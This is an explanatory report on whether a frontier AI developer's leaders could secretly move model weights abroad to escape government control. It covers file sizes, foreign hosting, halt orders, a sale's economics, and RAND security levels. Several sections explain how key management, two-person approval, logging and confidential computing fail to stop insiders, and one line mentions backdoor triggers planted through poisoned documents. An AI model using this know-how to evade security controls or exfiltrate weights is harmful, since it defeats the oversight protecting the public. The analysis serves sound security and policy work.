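# Could a frontier AI developer covertly transfer model weights abroad to escape government control?

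## What model weights are and what would count as a covert transfer

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a design (its architecture), the code that runs it, and a very long list of these numbers, which determine how it turns a question into an answer. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who can read the files can copy them. This is a problem for governments that want some say over the most capable models, because a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability) might send a copy to a foreign affiliate, buyer or government without telling anyone in its home country.

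In a covert transfer, a developer's leadership orders or tolerates the transfer of model weights to a foreign place or party and hides it from the government. Security specialists more often write about exfiltration, in which an outsider, an insider or an AI system removes weights without the developer's permission.

### Weights, checkpoints and copies

Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. Engineers save snapshots, called checkpoints, along the way, and the developer eventually picks one to release. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, describes inference as the phase that is spread across rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations, all using checkpoints that stay the same through millions of requests. The released version, which is the one most worth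 copying, is therefore already stored in many places.

Someone who obtains a copy of the weights gets most of what the developer paid for, though they still need chips, the architecture and people who can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind them. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. This makes weights easier both to guard and to send whole. A skilled person can also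 infer some of the developer's methods from the weights.

Most leading American models are closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to the model over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so transferring them secretly would achieve nothing. The question of covert transfer therefore arises only for closed-weight models.

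A developer that offers a closed model through an API can see users' requests, refuse them or close the account, but it has no such control over someone who holds a copy of the weights. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a study of open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), OpenAI describes working with Microsoft to find and cut off state-affiliated hackers who were using its models. OpenAI adds that it could not have done so had the weights been public, because the hackers could have run the model on their own hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so an adversary who has the files can remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

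### How large the files are

Take a model with 2 trillion parameters (roughly, individual weights), each stored in one byte:

- 2 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes.
- 2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 trillion bits.
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

The whole model fits on a few ordinary drives and can be sent over an unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second link in less than half an hour. Storing each parameter in two bytes instead of one doubles the storage space and the transfer time.

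The 2 trillion figure is an illustration. Developers of the leading closed models mostly do not disclose their sizes, and even RAND, which wrote that frontier models reach terabytes, relied on an outside estimate for GPT-4. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure, since a model ten times larger would still cross the same link in about four and a half hours. The assumption that the transfer is unrestricted matters more. RAND considers large file sizes helpful to defenders because a company can notice or block the copying of terabytes more easily than the copying of a short document.

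### Five cases that are easy to confuse

A model's weights could end up in another country in several quite different ways. These differ in who is deceived, and therefore in who both knows what happened and has a motive to disclose it.

| Case | Who is deceived | Who could raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service | The developer and its government | The developer's security staff, its cloud provider, intelligence agencies |
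| Theft by an employee | The developer's leadership and its government | Colleagues, security staff, managers |
| Covert transfer ordered by leadership | The government, and probably most staff, directors and investors | Employees who carry it out or come across it, a director, a cloud provider, someone at the receiving end |
| Open relocation of the company | Nobody | The government itself, which can read the announcement and object |
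| Lawful hosting abroad | Nobody | The host, an auditor or a regulator, if the developer breaks the agreed terms |

Theft has received most of the attention, with good reason. RAND identified one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and it addresses its recommendations to AI companies. That approach makes sense when the company is the victim, because it wants to know about the loss and gains by reporting it.

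That assumption fails when the company's leaders order the transfer. The security team may see it and assume it is approved business, or may have been told not to interfere. Everyone in the table's third row who could report the transfer works for the company, sells to it or has received something from it, so reporting it would go against their own interests.

The lines between these cases are sometimes unclear. If executives discover a theft and let the thief keep the copy, they have tolerated a transfer, and if they also hide it from the authorities, the transfer becomes covert. A company that announces a move abroad may have sent its weights there months earlier. The operator of a lawful foreign data centre may give the host government an extra copy with the developer's quiet consent. This last case is probably the hardest to detect, because the data centre was allowed to hold the first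 copy.

### How closed weights lawfully reach other countries

Developers routinely run closed models abroad, because some customers must keep their data in a particular region and because developers want to use whatever computing capacity is available. Chips must load a model's weights to run it, so a company that promises to do the computing in a given country must keep a copy of the weights there, at least in the machines' memory.

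According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, eligible business and education customers can have the model run only on chips in Europe, the United States or the United Arab Emirates. The UAE option covers only GPT-5.2, which is no longer among the company's newest models. Under Anthropic's *Data residency* settings, a request to Claude may by default run in any available geography. Customers can restrict it to the United States, which costs 10 per cent more on recent models. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* also lists regional options in Europe, Canada and Asia-Pacific countries including Japan, India and Australia, and refers European customers to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for country-specific deployment.

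The cloud companies' documentation is more specific about where models run. According to the *Claude Opus 5* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon can keep a request within a single region, route it among regions in the same part of the world, or send it anywhere. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the single-region option is available in Stockholm, Ireland and Melbourne as well as Virginia. Customers in Tokyo, Singapore and Mumbai have only the worldwide option, so the model they use may be running on another continent.

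Availability in a country is thus poor evidence that a copy is there, and the regions listed for a model can change quickly. AWS launched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Virginia and Stockholm in June 2026. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), published by the Japanese cloud firm Classmethod, reports that by 1 July the model was listed as active in three American regions, Ireland and Tokyo, but no longer in Stockholm. Classmethod's test requests through the worldwide route failed, so the list alone does not show where the model was running. For the successor, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page shows only worldwide routing for Frankfurt, Zurich and Stockholm on one of the service's interfaces.

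Google goes further and puts closed models inside customers' own buildings. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes one version of the service that stays connected to Google and another that runs on Google-supplied hardware with no outside connection. Both can run Gemini, Google's main model family, and the announcement quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS, a South Korean company, on using it in manufacturing. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers to confidential computing, a hardware technique that keeps data encrypted even while the processor works on it and lets someone check remotely which software is running. With this protection, a customer has the weights on site but should not be able to read them or take them elsewhere. "A copy abroad" can therefore mean anything from a sealed appliance to unencrypted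 files on a server.

Some deployments are national, meaning that a government takes part. Under a programme called OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI offers to help states build data centres on their own soil, in coordination with the US government. The first partner was the UAE. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The cluster is part of a larger plan between the two states, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as a five-gigawatt campus built on a government-to-government technology framework. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that after Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE began replacing the single ten-square-mile site with a dispersed network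 of smaller, hardened ones. Dispersal makes sense as a defence against missiles, but it also means that anyone who has to account for copies of the weights has more sites to inspect.

US regulators have drafted terms for keeping weights abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), now defunct, would have let companies headquartered in approved countries hold controlled weights in many other places without an individual licence. The facility had to meet set security requirements and could not be in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule's criteria of ownership, location and security remain sensible ones for judging a foreign copy. An American model running in Stockholm or Abu Dhabi is not suspicious in itself, so an investigator would need to know whether the developer disclosed that copy and who can read the weights.

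### What "escaping control" would mean

The question is whether a developer's leadership could place a usable copy of a frontier model beyond its home government's reach, keep the authorities from finding out in time, and so avoid a control that would otherwise have bound the company. Such controls include orders to halt, licence requirements, inspection and seizure, and a copy abroad weakens some of them more than others.

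A halt order requires a company to stop offering or running a model. A recent example involved Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter received on 12 June barred access by any foreign national anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known US use of export control powers against a particular frontier model.

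Amazon's Stockholm region had been offering Fable 5 that week, but this did not weaken the order. The government wrote to the company that controlled access, and the company obeyed while publicly disagreeing. So ordinary foreign hosting hardly weakens a halt order as long as the operator has staff and property at home and chooses to comply. A covert copy held by a foreign buyer could weaken it more, since the buyer may have no reason to comply. The order concerned only access, so the episode does not show whether Washington could have forced the deletion of a copy held overseas.

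Licensing requires a developer to get permission before sending model weights abroad. Once a version has been transferred covertly, refusing a licence cannot undo the transfer. The government can still punish the company and its executives. It also keeps some control over later versions, because the copy stays the same unless its new holder can train it further.

A transfer weakens inspection less, because officials can still examine the models, records and data centres on their own territory, and those records may reveal the transfer. But officials no longer have a complete picture, and to inspect a foreign site they need a reason to look there and the cooperation of the operator or the host state.

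Moving a copy of the weights abroad undermines seizure more than other government controls, at least when the government wants to be the model's only holder or to make sure that nobody runs it. A single surviving copy is enough to defeat either aim. A government that takes over a developer's servers and offices can still stop the company from training new models there, whatever files have gone abroad.

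## What a developer or foreign buyer would need besides the weights

What the holder of a copied model needs besides the weights depends on their goal. A company that hopes to run its whole business beyond its government's reach needs far more than an intelligence service that wants to use one model in secret.

### Why a whole company probably could not leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that an American developer would be stuck at home. To escape American leverage, the company would have to take its own chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad, because renting computers from American cloud providers would leave that leverage in place. The president could obstruct the move without asking Congress. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already cover AI chips, and shipping them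 out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns them. Emergency economic powers would let the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and Redwood counts transfers of model weights among these. Any cloud provider, bank or shipping company that helped would risk punishment too.

Redwood also thinks the company could not leave unnoticed, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate. A frontier company would also need to move millions of chips, and smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand.

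The evidence on chips mostly supports this. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has been installed in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. Even a foreign supplier may keep its chips in America. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will rent capacity from the London company for six years at a campus in West Virginia.

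Readers of the essay objected that the location of today's chips matters little over two years or more, because companies keep installing new ones. Epoch's figures partly support this. Additions to capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same pace, today's chips would make up about a sixth of it in two years (1 ÷ 2.5² = 0.16). A company willing to wait could put more of its new capacity abroad. Redwood replies that the US government could press chip manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, to cut the company off. That would work against a company that had openly broken with the government, but it is less clear that officials would act against one slowly expanding at sites they had approved, such as the campus in Abu Dhabi.

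The government has allowed chip sales to China and new data centres in the Middle East, so it may be less protective than Redwood assumes. The author accepts this as weak evidence against the argument but thinks the cases differ. Chip sales enrich American companies and make foreigners depend on them, and the government can stop the sales later, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back. Redwood expects the government to resist a move even to an allied country, noting that the US has threatened allies over chip controls and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. The distinction makes sense, but it is a political forecast that no frontier developer has yet tested.

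The need for employees is the weakest of the four barriers. Redwood cites no power to stop them from leaving, and foreign companies already recruit from American laboratories with little objection from the US government. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded the French developer Mistral, for example. According to the essay, staff could leave but probably couldn't keep up with the frontier without the company's money, chips and intellectual property.

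Access to money is a much stronger barrier. Most venture capital is American, and practically every major international bank wants to keep doing business in the US, so a company under sanctions would struggle even to pay salaries. It would also need a country to host it. Few countries are both rich enough to support a frontier developer and independent enough to resist American pressure, although the author suggests that Saudi Arabia might be one.

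That leaves intellectual property, which includes the weights. Redwood says that moving it would be illegal and probably detectable, because a very capable model that appeared without a long training run would look suspicious. However, one reader doubted that existing export rules cover weights at all, and emergency powers bind a company only after the president invokes them. A group that used the model privately would also not raise this suspicion, because outsiders would not see the model.

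Redwood therefore makes a good case that a company cannot leave, but that case depends on the company being large and visible. A 2-terabyte file is not large or visible in that way, and transferring it does not require anyone to resign, open a bank account or ship a chip.

### The dispute with the Pentagon and Britain's offers

Redwood cites a real dispute as an example of why a developer might want to leave. In February 2026, Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over military use of Claude and wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Pentagon's final offer on 26 February. President Trump then announced a government-wide ban on the company's products. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do business with it.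 Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, calls this a power play aimed at destroying the company. She notes that Congress wrote the relevant laws to address threats from foreign adversaries.

The formal designation followed in early March. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Amodei read the notice as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, which is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Some contractors still left, including Lockheed Martin, which said it would look to other suppliers. Microsoft decided it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence.

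The courts have since split. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one version of the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The same judge blocked Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse thinks it probably will (2026, *The D.C.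 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* describes proposals from Britain's science and technology department that ranged from a bigger London office to a dual listing of the company's shares. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wrote to Amodei to invite the company to the city. Anthropic already had an office there and about 200 employees in Britain. By June, both Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their London offices, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). But Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* reports that Anthropic chose Nasdaq in New York for its shares and used an investment platform to reach British buyers.

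Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the leaders of a frontier developer can come to regard their own government as a serious threat to the business. Neither the dispute nor the British offers show any plan to move model weights. Britain offered offices and a stock listing, and Anthropic responded to the Pentagon by going to court. When the government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users, it complied.

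### Running a model, selling access to it and training the next one

Suppose that someone abroad has the 2-terabyte model described earlier and wants only to run it for a small group. Accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, need to hold the weights in fast memory. Taking accelerators with 192 gigabytes each:

- 2 terabytes = 2,000 gigabytes.
- 2,000 ÷ 192 = 10.4, so the weights need at least 11 accelerators.
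- 11 × 192 = 2,112 gigabytes, which leaves 112 gigabytes free.

Eleven accelerators is a minimum, because a model also needs working memory. It stores intermediate results for each conversation, and these take up more room as conversations get longer and more people use the model at once. Manufacturers commonly sell accelerators in servers of eight, so a realistic small installation might have two servers, or sixteen accelerators. Together these hold 3,072 gigabytes, which would leave more than 1,000 for working memory. If the developer stores each parameter in two bytes, the weights alone need 21 accelerators.

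The holder needs the architecture, a few engineers, and software that can split the work among the chips. None of this is trivial, but many universities and medium-sized companies could manage it. Redwood compares smuggled batches of thousands of chips with a company's millions, but that comparison is not very reassuring here, because a single small batch would contain hundreds of times as many chips as this use requires. A foreign government or cloud company may well own enough already.

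A service selling access to millions of members of the public would need large data centres, because the number of chips required grows with the number of requests. It would also need electricity, support staff and a way to take payments. Customers would want to know who runs it. American sanctions could cut it off from banks and from many customers, and competitors could compare its model with others on the market. Against a public service, the barriers in Redwood's essay would work much as the essay describes.

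The new holder would need the most resources to train a successor. Building the next frontier model takes research staff, data, a great many chips and enough money to pay for failed experiments. The holder could adapt the copy to a particular task with far fewer resources, and could use it to help with research.

If a developer's leaders wanted to escape a government, a secret copy on 16 accelerators in another country would preserve the model but not the company. Their offices, employees and most of their chips would still be at home, and to build a new business from the copy they would eventually need everything on Redwood's list. A foreign buyer that needs only the model would be in a much better position.

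### A covert sale as a bargain

Most of Redwood's argument does not apply to a buyer that already has chips, engineers and money. No company has to move, so the transfer of intellectual property is the only step left for the American government to block. China is the obvious example, with about a tenth of the world's new computing capacity since 2022, but a few other rich states could also run a copy of the model. It is less clear whether a sale would make sense to both sides.

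In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission in April, Lohn (2026) says that the leading models have begun to offer a practical advantage, especially in finding weaknesses in software. Outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos at the time, so he argued that China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. American weights could also help Chinese companies improve their products and take business from American companies.

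But Lohn describes China's incentives as mixed. Its government blocks American AI services and, according to the US commerce secretary, its companies had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed them to import. Chinese officials may fear that an American supplier would cut them off in a crisis, or that a developer could build hidden behaviour into a model. Having the weights removes only the first fear. Lohn cites research in which 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a trigger, an input that makes it act differently.

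The buyer could partly check what it received by testing the copy and, if the developer also sold public access to the model, comparing the answers with those of the public version. This would expose a seller who had sent an older or much weaker model. An unreleased model has no public version for comparison, and even a long series of tests may never include the input that triggers hidden behavior. This uncertainty should lower the price more when the intended use is more sensitive.

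A buyer also has cheaper options. Developers in China and elsewhere publish capable open-weight models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two of these, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on one widely used index, at 60 per cent of the price. A developer can also use distillation, training its own model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities without copying its weights. Lohn notes that Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of doing this. A rational buyer would therefore pay only for what the secret copy adds to these alternatives.

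The terms of a possible sale can be written as a simple inequality. Let *V* be the copy's extra value to the buyer if it is genuine and safe, and *q* the buyer's estimate of the chance that it is. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities discover the sale, and *L* the loss the seller's leaders would suffer if they did. If both sides care only about expected gains, they can agree on a price *P* only when

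*p* × *L* < *P* < *q* × *V*.

The leaders of a successful developer have a lot to lose. *Anthropic reveals $80bn loss as AI giant files for blockbuster IPO* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing could value it at up to $2 trillion. If the executives who approve a sale together owned 1 per cent of a company worth that much, their shares would be worth $20 billion. If discovery would make those shares worthless, a 10 per cent chance of it would mean an expected loss of $2 billion, so they should refuse any lower price even before considering prison. Some governments could pay $2 billion, which is less than the $7.5 billion a year that Anthropic's contract with Nscale works out at. But it is a lot to pay for a product that the buyer cannot fully check and that the seller might also offer to somebody else.

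The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. A company that is close to bankruptcy, or whose leaders expect the government to take it over, has less to lose, so its minimum price is lower. Its leaders may also want something other than money, such as protection, electricity or a future home for the business. A seller is therefore more likely to be a developer in trouble than one that is doing well. The inequality also leaves out executives acting from political conviction or under threat, who may accept a price that makes no financial sense.

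The two sides would also find it hard to trust each other. No court would enforce the contract, so whichever side pays or delivers first may get nothing in return. Once the buyer has the files, it can copy them for others. It also holds evidence that could send the seller's leaders to prison, which it could use to demand the next model for free. Accountants and auditors may ask about the payment if it goes to the company, and executives who take the money themselves are secretly selling property that belongs to the shareholders.

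### How quickly a copy loses its value

The advantage of a copied model over what everyone else can use shrinks quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026 it was 93 days. The open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the closed model was Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Someone who had secretly bought Fable 5.1's weights on its release day would have had about two months before anyone could download a model with the same score.

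Several major open-weight models in the past arrived two to six months after a closed model of similar ability, so three months is a reasonable estimate of the current gap, but the gap isn't fixed. The estimate is also measured from public release. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a buyer who got a model before its release would have a longer lead.

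Cost reduces the value further. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost is *C* at the start, then after *t* years it is

*C* × 13⁻ᵗ.

At that rate the cost halves about every 3.2 months. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that newer frontier models beat older ones on cost as well as ability. The holder of an old copy therefore ends up with a model that is weaker than the newest ones and expensive for what it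 does.

The table applies these rates to a copy of a leading closed model obtained on the day of its public release, assuming the copy's own running cost stays the same.

| Time since release | Cost of the same ability elsewhere (copy = 100) | Best open-weight models, if the current lag holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100 | About three months behind |
| 3 months | 53 | About equal in general ability |
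| 6 months | 28 | Ahead in general ability |
| 12 months | 8 | Well ahead in general ability |

The losses in the cost column are probably somewhat too high, because the holder could buy better chips or improve the software that runs the copy. Cost matters much less to a small group than to a company that sells access to millions. An intelligence agency with 16 accelerators, for example, may not care that a competitor can answer the same question for a quarter of the price.

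A few months' lead could still be worth buying mainly because of cyber capability, where open-weight models lag further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi's weights on 4 November, so a secret copy of Mythos 5 would have kept its advantage on these tests for nearly five months.

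A model's cyber abilities are also most valuable while the model is new. Attackers can exploit a software vulnerability until users install a patch, and whoever has the strongest model may find it first. An intruder who breaks into a network before then may steal documents or keep access that remains useful for years, after free models have caught up. This makes an intelligence service a more plausible buyer than a company that wants to sell a chatbot.

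This advantage also has limits. Lohn thought in April that the risk of AI greatly increasing China's ability to break into networks was still more hypothetical than real. Open-weight models already provide some of the same ability. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 for each of six versions. A buyer would have to value what the newest closed model can do beyond what open-weight models can.

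Because the difference keeps shrinking, a buyer would want the next model within months, and then the one after that. Each delivery would put the seller's leaders at risk again and give employees and security staff another chance to notice it.

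## Security controls inside the company and whom they restrain

Employees and security staff can notice a transfer only if the company's controls reveal it. Most of those controls restrain outsiders and ordinary staff. The executives who might order a covert transfer usually have authority over the people who run the controls.

### RAND's five levels and what came after them

The usual vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 study, which grades a company's defences by the strongest attacker they could probably stop.

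| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, possibly with existing access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
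| SL5 | The same organisations' top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale first covers insiders at SL3, alongside criminal gangs. That level fits a bribed engineer, who has some access but must get round the controls that limit it. A chief executive can order a transfer without getting round any controls, so a company could reach SL5 and still have little protection against its own leaders. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces the RAND study's catalogue of attack methods, which includes bribes, extortion, placing a candidate in a job and "organizationally approved access". The last is the closest to a covert transfer, but in the catalogue the company is the victim.

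Later work has extended the scale. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it to the know-how behind models, with 44 methods of attack and five "insight security levels". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is working on the top level. According to its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, national security officials and chip suppliers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls to supplement the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare, with the goal of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

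Developers have said little about which level they meet. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the task force said nobody had stated the levels publicly and offered a personal estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that outside estimate is right, their defences should stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, but a foreign intelligence service could probably breach them.

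### What each control stops and who can switch it off

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded one, which may be a forgotten backup. According to the 2025 talk, some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, though the speaker expected companies to confine them to data centres. The SL5 standard's chapter *Security Architecture* goes much further. It places weights in enclaves, isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections, and restricts each enclave to a single facility. A model on such a network seems unable to answer requests from the public, so the design probably suits unreleased models best. Even then, whoever runs the company's infrastructure can approve another copy, and one more abroad may not look odd.

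Encrypted files can be read only with the right key, so a thief who takes a drive or taps a cable gets nothing useful. For links between facilities, the SL5 standard calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. But the team that manages the keys can still decrypt the weights or send a recipient both the files and a key, and encryption would then prevent anyone else from reading the covert shipment.

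Confidential computing, the technique that Google uses for models in customers' buildings, ties the key to particular software. It works roughly like this:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program that someone has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. A key server checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs.
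4. If it finds a match, the server sends the decryption key into protected memory, which the machine's administrator cannot read.

Encrypting the weights so that only approved programs on protected hardware can decrypt them keeps out most of the developer's own engineers and whoever operates the machines. It does not restrain the people who control the list of approved programs, since they can add one that exports the weights. It also does not protect copies that the developer made before encrypting the model. Training produces the weights inside the developer's own systems, so earlier checkpoints may sit outside the protected hardware.

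Many security plans also require two people to approve access. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced this rule for its weights. It works well against a lone insider or a stolen password. Suppose that one employee in ten would go along with an improper request. Two approvers chosen at random would then both agree only once in a hundred times:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The calculation assumes that the two approvers decide independently. If both report to the executive who wants the transfer, a refusal is less likely to stop it, because the executive can ask somebody else. The approvers may also have no reason to refuse a request from the executive that has a plausible business purpose.

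Access logs record which account read which file, and when. They let investigators reconstruct a theft and may deter employees who know about them, but they do not block anything. Administrators can usually turn logging off, and management decides how long to keep the records. Even a complete log might show only that an authorised engineer copied a file to an approved destination.

Staff vetting is meant to keep out people whom a foreign intelligence service has sent or could pressure. Employees have been convicted of stealing from AI companies, and *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, counts sophisticated insiders among the main threats to frontier data centres. But a company's security department reports to its management, so it is badly placed to investigate the chief executive. Government clearances would have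 outsiders do the vetting, but they would also give officials a say in who runs the company, which a developer in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon would probably not welcome.

### What developers have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve developers' published policies. They include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0), all from 2025. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 texts are better evidence of how developers have thought about insiders than of the policies' current terms.

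Google DeepMind tied its policy most closely to RAND's scale. It recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for several kinds of misuse up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND's scale addresses insider threats only from SL3 upward, so protecting a model at SL2 would not have committed DeepMind to defending it against a determined employee.

Anthropic used its own scale, on which the ASL-3 security standard aimed to stop most thieves, including criminal groups and ordinary employees. Version 2.2 publicly excluded insiders working for a state and sophisticated insiders, roughly meaning employees who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process weights. These are the employees best able to take a model.

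OpenAI's framework required stronger security once a model reached "High" capability. It described types of control, such as restricted access, without naming a RAND level. That made it harder for an outsider to compare with the other two policies, because the same controls could stop very different attackers depending on how well the company ran them. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

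METR's comparison describes weight security as measures to "prevent model weight access by unauthorized actors". This definition is sensible for theft, but it omits transfers that the company's leadership has authorised. A company could fully keep a promise to take such measures while its chief executive sent a copy of the weights abroad.

State law adds little. In his April testimony, Lohn said the relevant California and New York statutes make only generic demands for incident reports and cyber defences. He suggested that the federal cybersecurity agency might order specific measures, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways. He also wanted Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before helping them with energy, finance or construction. That would give the government some leverage, though an assurance signed by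 the chief executive would be least reliable if the chief executive were involved in the transfer.

### Two incidents in October 2026

On 9 October US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found a recorder around 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

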